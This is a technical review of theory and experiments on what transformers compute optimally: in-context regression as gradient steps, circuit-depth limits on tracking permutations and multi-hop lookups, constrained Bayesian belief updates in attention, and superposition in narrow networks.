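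The best function depends much less on how the answers are generated. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear rule with random nonlinear functions, including neural networks of any depth, drawn from a distribution that stays the same when the inputs are rotated or the function's sign is reversed. The best single layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression, though the step size may change. A network taking this step is therefore only weak evidence that its training tasks were linear.

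### More layers and more steps

For two layers, Ahn and colleagues proved that the optimum is two gradient steps when the data are standard normal and the weights are restricted to stop the first layer from altering the inputs for the second. In the case with ten examples and one dimension, the best step sizes are about 0.52 and 1.15. The remaining error is 8/((n + 2)(n + 4)), or 1/21, compared with 1/6 for one layer.

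For deeper networks, they proved only that certain settings that perform preconditioned gradient descent are critical points, where the loss is flat but not necessarily at its lowest. In their experiments, three-layer networks did converge to such settings, with a loss close to zero. Without the restrictions, the layers also transformed the inputs to make later steps more effective, so counting gradient steps alone can underestimate what a deep network can do.

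Bordelon and colleagues studied a network that applies the same layer repeatedly, in the limit of many dimensions and with gradient training from zero. With α noise-free examples per dimension, their formula implies a remaining error of 1/(1 + α) for one layer, so a single layer still leaves half the error when α is 1. (They print the square of 1/(1 + α), which doesn't follow from the formula.) As the number of layers grows, the error falls to 1 − α if α is below 1, and to zero otherwise. This is the Bayes-optimal error, so enough depth closes the capacity gap.

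A network can also take more steps by generating tokens. In Huang and colleagues' version of the task, a single layer writes its current estimate of the slopes as a new token, reads it back, and improves it by another gradient step. They proved that a number of steps proportional to log d is enough to recover the slopes almost exactly from slightly more than d examples. A one-layer network that has to answer immediately can't do this, whatever its weights.

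A trained network won't necessarily use extra steps well. Takanami and Pehlevan trained a layer to estimate the slopes in one step and then ran it repeatedly. If the layer had trained on too few different tasks, the effect of small errors in its weights grew with each repetition, so longer reasoning made the answer worse. With two noise-free examples per dimension and no penalty on the weights, their formula puts the threshold at 3.5 training tasks per dimension, above which further steps reduce the error. The harm therefore comes from the training gap, since the same architecture with better weights would benefit from the extra steps.

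### Softmax attention

Standard transformers use softmax attention, so the results for linear attention matter more if they also hold for softmax. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), He, Pan and colleagues trained single softmax layers on the same kind of regression. A layer can run several copies of attention in parallel, called heads. One softmax head can only average the examples' answers, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new input. With two or more heads, the network learned to subtract one such average from another, and the result was close to a single gradient step.

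For 40 slightly noisy examples in five dimensions, He and colleagues' approximate formula for the loss implies that the error beyond the noise is about 0.12 with two heads and 0.27 with one. The approximation improves as the number of examples grows. With infinitely many examples, the advantage of two heads disappears. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that a softmax head in that limit computes the same predictor as a linear one. The proof uses the fact that weighting normally distributed inputs by the exponential of a linear score only shifts their mean, by an amount proportional to the score's slope.

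The optimum still depends on such details when examples are few. Ahn and colleagues also solved the case in which the layer sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones. In one dimension, this layer ignores every example whose input has the opposite sign to the new input. With ten examples, its best step size is 4/3 and its remaining error is 1/3, twice that of linear attention. Linear attention does worse on other tasks. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) studies one in which the answer depends on a single token whose position varies, and calculates the lowest loss that linear attention can reach.

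### Hard cases for the definition

If an architecture can compute the Bayes-optimal predictor, the capacity gap is zero and the architecture's limits explain none of the network's errors. This can happen even with a single layer. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) describes how gradient training of one linear-attention layer reaches the Bayes-optimal loss for linear regression when prompts are infinitely long. In the worked example, the gap of 2/(n + 2) falls to 0.02 with 98 examples. The layer's limits are therefore easier to detect with short prompts, where the theory predicts a sizeable error.

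Sometimes several settings of the weights are equally optimal. In the worked example, doubling one weight and halving another leaves the estimate unchanged, so the theory predicts what the layer computes but not its individual weights. He et al. found the same with softmax attention, where the computation can be divided among the heads in many ways, and some heads can drop out entirely, without changing the prediction.

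A tie between different functions is more serious. Suppose a network could read only one of the ten examples. Its best step size would be 1/3 and its error 2/3, whichever example it read. The ten possible functions have equal losses but give different answers to the same prompt. The definition then picks out a set of functions, and a theorist can predict only what they have in common. Predicting which example the network reads would require knowing something about its training.

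If the weights can take any value, there may also be no best setting. In He and colleagues' formula for two heads, the loss keeps falling but never reaches its lower limit as the weights that determine the attention scores shrink towards zero, provided that the output weights grow to compensate. A cap on weight norm would restore a best setting, and so would finite numerical precision, because it leaves only finitely many settings. In He and colleagues' experiments, the point at which training stopped depended partly on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

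The optimum can also be a poor guide to performance on new data, because it is optimal only for the training distribution. Suppose a layer has learned the best step size for ten standard normal inputs. If all the inputs are then doubled, its error becomes about 7.7 times that of always answering zero. The best layer for the doubled inputs would use a quarter of the step size, and its error would be 1/6 that of always answering zero. The extra error belongs to neither gap, since training succeeded on the data it had, but the theory predicts its size without any fitted parameter.

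Changing the number of examples can do similar damage. He and colleagues found that linear attention performs poorly on sequences longer than those in training unless its sums are rescaled. If the layer that learned from ten examples receives 40 and adds them up with the same weights, its error is six times that of always answering zero. The Bayes-optimal predictor would never do worse with more examples. Softmax attention handles longer sequences better because its weights always add up to one. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives a way to reduce the harm from changed data by adjusting how sharply attention concentrates on the best-matching tokens.

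Extra layers can increase the error when the inputs change after training. Bordelon and colleagues derived the loss of a network trained on inputs with one fixed spread and tested on inputs with another. With unlimited examples in one dimension, doubling the size of each input gives a one-layer network 9 times the error of always answering zero, and a two-layer network 81 times, because each layer overshoots and multiplies the error left by the one before. When the directions of greatest spread varied randomly between training sequences, the network could not fit its steps to particular directions. Training then led to plain gradient descent with the same step size in every direction, and extra layers reduced the loss even with unlimited examples.

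## Limits on what transformers can compute, used as constraints

A single layer of linear attention is simple enough for theorists to write down every estimate it can compute and pick the best one. Nobody has done this for a deep transformer with softmax attention, but theorists have proved that it can't compute certain functions, whatever its weights. These are results about expressivity, the range of functions an architecture can compute. Researchers can use them as constraints without having to guess the limits or fit them to behaviour.

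### Circuits of fixed depth

The main results compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a collection of gates that turn 0s and 1s into 0s and 1s. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The gates can take any number of inputs and include AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1.

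A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 if it stores its numbers with about log n bits each.

1. At each position, the feed-forward network works on a fixed number of such numbers, which a small circuit of fixed depth can do.
2. Attention multiplies numbers, adds up as many as n of them and divides. Threshold circuits can do all of this in fixed depth.
3. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount of depth, and a fixed number of layers adds up to a fixed total.

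*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends this result to wide networks. Widening a transformer does not take it out of TC0 as long as the width grows no faster than a power of n.

The class NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each gate can take only two inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists expect that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0, but no one has proved this.

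### Tracking shuffled cups

Five cups in a row go through a long sequence of shuffles. Each shuffle is a permutation, which rearranges the cups among the five places. Shuffle A moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. Shuffle B does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. The task is to work out where every cup ends up.

A finite automaton can do this. It has a fixed number of states, reads one symbol at a time, and looks up its next state in a table. Here each state is an arrangement of the cups. There are 120 arrangements, or 60 if every shuffle, like A and B, is even (equivalent to an even number of swaps).

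The order of the shuffles matters. A followed by B takes a ball from place 2 to place 4, but B followed by A takes it to place 3. If the order made no difference, a network could count how often each shuffle occurred, which attention can do by averaging over the whole sequence.

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that shuffles of five cups can imitate any circuit in NC1. Doing nothing stands for "false" and some shuffle stands for "true". Computing "p and q" means performing p's shuffle, then q's, then reversing p's, then reversing q's. If either is false, the remaining shuffles cancel. If p's shuffle is A and q's is B, the cups in places 2, 3 and 5 end up rotated. This is again a rotation of three cups, so it can be the input to another gate. With four cups or fewer, nesting gates this way soon puts every cup back where it started. Each level of gates makes the sequence four times longer,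 so a circuit whose depth is proportional to log n becomes a sequence whose length is only a power of n.

A fixed-depth circuit that could track five cups over sequences of any length could therefore solve every problem in NC1. No fixed-depth transformer can do that unless TC0 equals NC1.

### Is the assumption still open?

This limit would disappear if TC0 and NC1 were equal. The question was worth checking again in 2026 because AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that year, some of them against expert opinion. For example, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, although the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2.

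None of these results seems to settle whether TC0 equals NC1. The computer-science results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) include a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but nothing on TC0 or NC1. In November OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1. Nine days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that P versus NP was still open and that he did not expect a proof soon, but Aaronson had written that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close.

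### Adding layers

A network can combine the shuffles in pairs instead of going through them one by one. For example, suppose the sequence is A, B, A, A and the ball starts in place 2. One part of the network computes that A followed by B moves a ball from place 2 to place 4, while another computes that A followed by A leaves a ball in place 4 where it is. Combining the two results shows that the ball ends in place 4. Neither part can wait for the ball's position, so each has to record where all five places go. Every round halves the number of shuffles left, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds.

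Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can do this for any finite automaton with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A round takes several layers partly because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers stored, so the network must use some layers to erase old values. If every round reuses the same block of layers, the block needs eight layers.

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 shuffles because it ignores the rounding.) So if an 80-layer language model loses track of the cups after 50 shuffles, a lack of layers is not the reason.

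The same doubling helps determine whether two points in a road network are connected. There is a route of at most eight roads between them if some midpoint is at most four roads from each. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 10²⁸ for that many points. Even the 128 points that 32 layers can handle would take about two million tokens, so context length is the tighter limit.

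A third task comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. In one hop, the network finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the final a leads back to the previous a, which b follows. A second hop leads from that b to the b before it, which c follows, so the two-hop answer is c. Once every position has found where one hop leads, it can look up where that position's own hop leads, which gives two hops. Each further lookup doubles the number of hops, so the number of steps needed grows much more slowly than the number of hops. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

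They also showed that the depth has to grow with log k if the width is small compared with k. This lower bound assumes a conjecture, unproven when they wrote, that many machines with small memories need about log N rounds of messages to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. For the cups, the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ implies only that no fixed depth is enough, not how fast the depth has to grow.

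### Adding generated tokens

A transformer can also store intermediate results in the tokens it generates, as in the regression task, which is called chain of thought. If it writes down the arrangement of the cups after each shuffle, the next step needs only that arrangement and one more shuffle. A fixed-depth network can then track the cups for as long as it has room to write.

Merrill and Sabharwal give a short proof that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even when it writes a chain of tokens whose length is proportional to log n. With V possible tokens, there are V^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ V) chains of length c·log₂ n. This is a power of n, so a circuit can try all the chains in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written.

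| What grows with the input length n | Can the network track any finite automaton? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Width, as a power of n | No |
| Generated tokens, in proportion to log n | No |
| Depth, in proportion to log n | Yes |
| Generated tokens, in proportion to n | Yes |

The "no" entries assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. A transformer needs at most 45 layers to track 1,024 shuffles if it answers immediately. With 32 layers, it could process the shuffles in blocks of about 60 and write down the arrangement after each block, which would take about 17 tokens in total.

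Long chains of thought can do much more than track automata. Sanford and colleagues cite work showing that transformers can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, if the length of the chain of thought grows as a power of the machine's running time. Transformers with depth proportional to log n probably can't match that. For example, they can't evaluate arbitrary circuits unless every problem with a fast step-by-step solution also has a very fast parallel one, which few theorists expect.

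### Testing the predicted depths

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on 0 to 16 hops, using sequences of 100 tokens drawn from four letters. They trained each network for 100,000 steps, with 32 new sequences per step, and then tested it on 100 sequences for each number of hops.

| Layers | Most hops the construction can do | Most hops with good accuracy after training |
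|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 31 | 16 (the most tested) |

The number of hops doubled with each layer, as predicted. Sanford and colleagues describe the threshold as identical to their formula, but these figures fit better if log₂ k is rounded up. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as one more layer, but it added 2.4 million weights to the four-layer network, compared with only 0.2 million for a fifth layer.

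The attention patterns were further evidence for the doubling explanation. In a six-layer network, a head in the first layer linked each token to the one before it, and a head in the second matched the one-hop lookups almost exactly. Heads in later layers matched longer hops. The network had therefore learned something close to the algorithm in the proof, which the accuracy figures alone couldn't have shown.

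Merrill and Sabharwal tested the five-cup task, using even shuffles only. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers and a width of 512, and recorded the longest sequence after which a network still gave the right arrangement at least 95% of the time. They used the best of several runs at each depth. The results roughly fitted the line

layers = 4.8·log₂(length) − 15.8.

Each doubling of the length thus took 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the construction. But the line gives about 310 shuffles for 24 layers and 23 for six, whereas the construction guarantees only 16 and one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a certain depth is enough, not that a shallower network must fail. However, treating the construction as the architecture's optimum would have underestimated the number of shuffles the 24-layer network could handle by a factor of about 20.

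Increasing the width helped far less than adding layers. With six layers, each doubling of the width added about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 7 × 10¹⁴ to match the one with 24 layers. However, the trend is based on only four widths, from 128 to 1,024.

These experiments measure what the networks learned, which may be less than they could represent. Training on long shuffle sequences from the start failed, so Merrill and Sabharwal began with two shuffles and repeatedly doubled the length.

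### What a fixed-depth network can do instead

When a sequence of shuffles is too long for a network to track, the best remaining strategy depends on which shuffles are likely. Suppose each shuffle is drawn at random from all 120 permutations of five items. A fixed-depth network can still determine whether the number of odd permutations is odd or even, since Merrill and Sabharwal showed that seven layers are enough to find a remainder. This rules out half of the possible final arrangements, so the chance of guessing the right one rises from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60, and the log loss falls from 6.9 bits to 5.9.

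This count doesn't help if all the shuffles are even, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment. Ignoring a single shuffle also leaves all 60 arrangements equally likely, so a model that tracks all but one shuffle can do no better than guessing.

For these random even shuffles, failure in the worst case implies failure on average, because if a fixed-depth network were right on most random sequences, we could use it to solve any particular sequence.

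1. Between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, insert a random shuffle and its reversal, which cancel out. Add one more random shuffle at the end.
2. Merge each original shuffle with the random ones on either side of it. The merged shuffles are now completely random, so the network is probably right about them.
3. Undo the last random shuffle to get an answer to the original sequence.
4. Repeat this many times and take the most common answer.

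All of these steps fit in a circuit of fixed depth, so unless TC0 equals NC1, no fixed-depth network can keep giving correct answers on most random sequences as they get longer.

The average loss can be very different with other data. Suppose a sequence has 100 steps and each has a 98% chance of leaving the cups alone. A network that picks out the real shuffles and can combine up to four of them will be right about 95% of the time. The capacity gap is now small, although the automaton and the impossibility theorem are the same.

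### From an impossibility to a best approximation

An optimality explanation needs to go from "this network can't compute the Bayes-optimal predictor" to "this network computes the best approximation it can". The impossibility proofs alone don't justify that step. They show that a network must fail on some inputs, but the capacity gap is an average over the training distribution, where those inputs may be rare.

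The proofs also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas every real network has a longest input. At any fixed length, a large enough network can do the task. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) shows that a simple feed-forward network can reproduce essentially any circuit exactly if its size and shape can follow the circuit's. To explain why a network fails on 50 shuffles, a theorist would need to prove that a network of its size can't handle 50, and the theorems about TC0 don't give limits for specific sizes.

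Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, come closer by asking how large a network must be to approximate a function within a given error. Their answer depends on the algorithm that computes the function. For example, to find the shortest route between every pair of points on a map, it is enough for the number of weights to grow with the logarithm of the accuracy required. But this is again an upper bound on the size needed, so a smaller network might do just as well.

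Even an exact limit would only rule out functions, without identifying the best of those that remain. The results for linear attention were more informative because they identified the best one. In the deeper case, Sanford and colleagues' networks had some success even with too few layers for the doubling method, and the theorem does not predict how much. Sanford and colleagues suggest that these networks may have memorised recent tokens, since their width of 128 was greater than the sequence length of 100. Also, with only four letters and no letter twice in a row, one hop goes back just three tokens on average, so a few hops rarely lead far.

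The proofs predict how different architectures should fail at the same task. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A single recurrent layer can track the cups through any number of shuffles, because its summary only has to hold their current arrangement. But on k hops, Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs at least k layers, unless its width grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the sequence. Transformers should therefore do better on many hops, and recurrent networks on long sequences of shuffles. A theorist can make both predictions before training either network, and the limit on recurrent networks doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

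## Bayesian updating as attention has to carry it out

For one small case, researchers have proposed a formula for what a transformer computes when it can't compute the Bayes-optimal predictor. They took the equation for optimal updating, replaced the part that attention can't compute, and compared the result with the internals of trained networks.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model generates tokens from a state that the observer never sees. At each step the state may change at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the model emits a token. To predict the next token as well as possible, the observer must work out the probability of each state given all the tokens so far. These probabilities make up the belief state. They add up to one, so with three states every belief state is a point in a triangle, called the belief simplex. At a corner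 the observer is certain of the state, and at the centre all three states are equally likely.

The usual test case is a process called Mess3, which has three states, three tokens (A, B and C) and two parameters, x and α. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. The state it ends up in then emits its own token (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability α, and each of the other tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

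Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. Let T⁽ᶻ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting token z. After token z, the exact new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ᶻ⁾).

For Mess3, this amounts to two steps.

1. Allow for a change of state by replacing each probability p with x + (1 − 3x)p.
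2. Multiply the probability of the state whose token appeared by α and the other two by (1 − α)/2, then rescale all three so that they add up to one.

Plotting the beliefs after every possible sequence gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because each token maps the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself.

### The triangle inside a trained network

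In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict Mess3 tokens and looked for this fractal in its activations, the numbers it computes at each position. They estimated the belief state from the activations with a linear regression, called a linear probe. The 64 activations after the last layer contained a two-dimensional pattern that closely resembled the predicted fractal. When they shuffled which belief state was paired with which activations and refitted the probe, all its estimates collapsed to the centre, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

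In Mess3, every belief state implies different probabilities for the next token, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore also tested a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 only if the two bits differ. This process has 36 belief states, and many of them imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities, so the network had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting tokens after the next one.

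Optimal prediction requires these distinctions, but a linear probe need not be able to recover them. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) shifted the original Mess3 network's activations along the directions that an ordinary regression had found, and the predictions hardly changed. About 92% of the probe's weight was on a single direction in which the activations barely vary. A regression with a penalty on large weights found directions that did steer the predictions, mostly as expected from the theory, but the triangle it recovered was visibly distorted, with about 40 times the error. The network therefore seems to use beliefs, but in a rougher form than the sharp fractal suggests.

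### Adding up separate corrections

Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updates its beliefs. The research group Simplex (2025) describes why the update is puzzling. The exact rule is recursive, computing each new belief from the previous belief and the next token, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. In a one-layer network, what attention reads at an earlier position reflects only that token and its position, because no earlier layer has combined it with information from other tokens.

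Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, wrote down an update that fits this limit:

constrained belief = π + Σₛ [ P(current state | token s) − π ].

Here π is the belief before any tokens arrive, which is 1/3 for each state in Mess3, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. Each term is the correction we would make to π if we had observed only that token. In Mess3, a correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step since its token appeared, because the state may have changed since then.

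Suppose α is 0.6 and x is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55, and the tokens are A, A. After the first A, both rules give state 1 a probability of 0.6. The exact rule then allows for a change of state, which lowers that probability to 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.48 and leaves 0.26 for each of the other states. The second A multiplies these by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, giving 0.288, 0.052 and 0.052. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives state 1 a probability of 0.735. The constrained rule starts from 0.333 and adds 0.267 for the latest A and 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.147 for the earlier one, which gives 0.747.

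| Tokens seen | Exact belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| A, A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| A, B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| A, A, A | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 |
| A, A, B | 0.383, 0.463, 0.154 | 0.427, 0.486, 0.086 |

Under the exact rule, the effect of a token depends on the current belief, so the third A in a row adds only 0.234 to the probability of state 1. Under the constrained rule, every new A adds 0.267.

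### Comparing the equation with trained networks

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with many settings of α and x. The equation predicts in detail these networks' embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before attention), value vectors (each token's contribution to the attention output before weighting), attention weights and resulting activations. The rate at which attention should fade follows from x, which the experimenters chose, so it is not a fitted parameter.

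| Part of the network | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to earlier tokens | Falls by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, whatever the tokens are | Close match, with almost no dependence on the tokens |
| Direction of the value vectors | One direction per token | Three clusters, pointing to the corners of a triangle |
| Length of the value vectors | Shorter for a token that gets more attention from the next position | The first token got extra attention and had a shorter vector |
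| Embeddings | Parallel to the value vectors | Parallel, but with the wrong sign at the first two positions |
| Activations after attention | A fractal that differs from the exact belief geometry | Close match for α between 0.2 and 0.6, gradually worse outside that range |

Piotrowski and colleagues say they can't yet explain the wrong signs. They compared the fractals by plotting them side by side, using the directions in which the activations vary most, sometimes slightly rotated. Because they didn't fit a probe to the beliefs, the problem Emneby and colleagues found with ordinary regression is less of a worry here.

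The equation also predicts that one attention head is too few when x is above 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3x is then negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the state changes at every step, so an A one step ago is evidence against state 1, while an A two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't add a token's vector at one distance and subtract it at the next. In the experiments, one-head networks predicted worse at these settings and had an incomplete belief geometry. Two-head networks learned the predicted solution, in which the heads cover alternate distances and have opposite value vectors.

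### From the sum to the full belief

The feed-forward network (MLP) that follows attention can't get any more information from earlier tokens, but it can move the points that attention has produced. With the settings above, it has to lower the probability of state 1 after three As from 0.827 to 0.788. The correction is much larger in the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues trained, where α was 0.85 and x was 0.05. There the constrained rule gives state 1 a "probability" of 1.29 after two As, well outside the triangle, while the exact value is 0.97.

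Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after the feed-forward network closely matched the exact belief geometry. They describe the change as a smooth warping that stretches some regions and compresses others while keeping them apart. They derived the attention step from an equation, but they only observed this warping. In the published version of the paper, they extend the analysis to deeper networks and report that later layers refine the constrained beliefs from the first.

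It would have been hard to detect any of this from the loss alone. After three As, a predictor that used the constrained belief directly would have an expected log loss only about 0.0002 bits above the optimum, compared with 0.031 bits for one that ignored the tokens. Matching the attention weights and the geometry is a much stricter test, and it partly addresses Chater and Oaksford's worry about near-optimal scores.

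However, attention could compute a more accurate sum than the constrained equation. Neighbouring tokens in Mess3 tend to agree, so adding their corrections in full counts some of the evidence twice. For two tokens at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, multiplying the latest token's correction by 0.96 and the earlier one's by 0.85 would halve the mean squared distance from the exact belief. For long sequences, the weights in the most accurate sum would be multiplied by about 0.47 per step instead of 0.55. The trained attention roughly followed the 0.55 pattern. If that pattern is optimal, it must be because of what the feed-forward network can do with the sum, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't prove this. Mahankali and colleagues, by contrast, proved that one gradient step is the best a linear-attention layer can do.

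### Other processes and longer training

The constrained equation fails on the XOR process. A single bit gives no information about the state one or more steps later, so the correction from every earlier token is zero, and the constrained belief depends only on the latest token. No transformation of that belief could recover the XOR of two earlier bits. Attention could still pass the earlier bits to the feed-forward network to combine, so the equation doesn't describe the best use of the architecture on this process.

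The belief states themselves appear in networks trained on more complicated processes. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a linear probe recovered the beliefs about two processes that influence each other, with an R² of at least 0.992 for both. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), networks keep beliefs about independent processes in separate sets of directions. Three independent copies of Mess3 have 27 joint states, so a single joint belief takes 26 numbers, while three separate beliefs take two numbers each. The networks used separate beliefs even when they were wide enough for the joint one, so a shortage of width can't be the reason.

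*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) examines much longer training. In 16 four-layer networks trained on Mess3 for 10 million steps, the error of a linear probe for the exact beliefs kept falling. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the error eventually rose and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't express the exact beliefs and may settle on a nearby representation it can express. This would fit an explanation in terms of the architecture's optimum, but the evidence comes from a single run, and a simple model of the process did not match the curve quantitatively.

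### Belief states in language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open pretrained language models on sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the language models' activations to represent a different belief, the predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied, but changing them to represent a random belief did not have this effect.

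In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion from similar experiments. They argue that language models approximate the optimal recursive update from a limited window of recent tokens instead of carrying it out. In one model they could read the exact belief from the activations, but replacing those activations did not steer the predictions. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process and found that it had learned almost exactly the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens.

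This predictor resembles the constrained belief, which is also a weighted sum over past tokens. At x = 0.15, a token eight steps back has less than 1% of the weight of the latest one, so cutting off the sum there would change little. The results of the two language model studies are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Balcells and colleagues found that the predictions of their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens. A belief computed from a few recent tokens can be close to the exact one, which makes the two hard to distinguish with a probe. For most processes, though, the activations contained more information about the exact belief than correlations between neighbouring tokens could account for.

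The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states. A linear probe recovered the optimal beliefs with an R² of only 0.49 and identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an optimal observer. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for belief triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in a language model with no planted variable. Such shapes can also arise when several features cover different parts of one variable, so the search included tests of prediction and of intervention. Only one candidate had support from both.

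## Limited width and the choice of which features to represent

The networks trained on three copies of Mess3 were wide enough to represent every belief they needed. A language model may not be, because text has an enormous number of features, or properties that could help predict the next token. For example, a passage may be in French or mention a particular singer. If a network is too narrow to represent every feature accurately, even the best possible network with that architecture must omit some features or represent them badly.

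Theorists usually assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. To represent several features at once, the network adds their directions, each multiplied by the strength of the feature. In a layer of width two, the activations are points in a plane. Two features can then have perpendicular directions, so that neither affects the reading of the other. A third direction can't be perpendicular to both, so the third feature disturbs the reading of at least one of the others, which is called interference. In general, a layer of width d can represent at most d features without interference. Representing more features than that is called superposition.

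### Dropping, keeping or sharing a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that have to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Each feature xᵢ is active with probability p, in which case its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is 0. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h = Wx and reconstructs it as

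x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the expected value of ΣIᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. With unlimited width, a network could copy the list exactly, so the whole loss of the best narrow network is its capacity gap.

The simplest case has two features and a width of one. Elhage and colleagues compared three arrangements.

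- Keep only x₁. The network reconstructs x₁ exactly and always outputs the average value, p/2, for x₂. The loss is I₂(p/3 − p²/4).
- Keep only x₂. The loss is I₁(p/3 − p²/4).
- Share the dimension by storing h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). Both are right unless both features are active, when each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The loss is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6.

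The table gives the losses when x₁ has an importance of 1.

| p | Importance of x₂ | Keep only x₁ | Keep only x₂ | Share | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 | Keep either one |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.003 | Share |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.031 | 0.0017 | Keep only x₁ |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.54 | 0.031 | 0.085 | Keep only x₂ |

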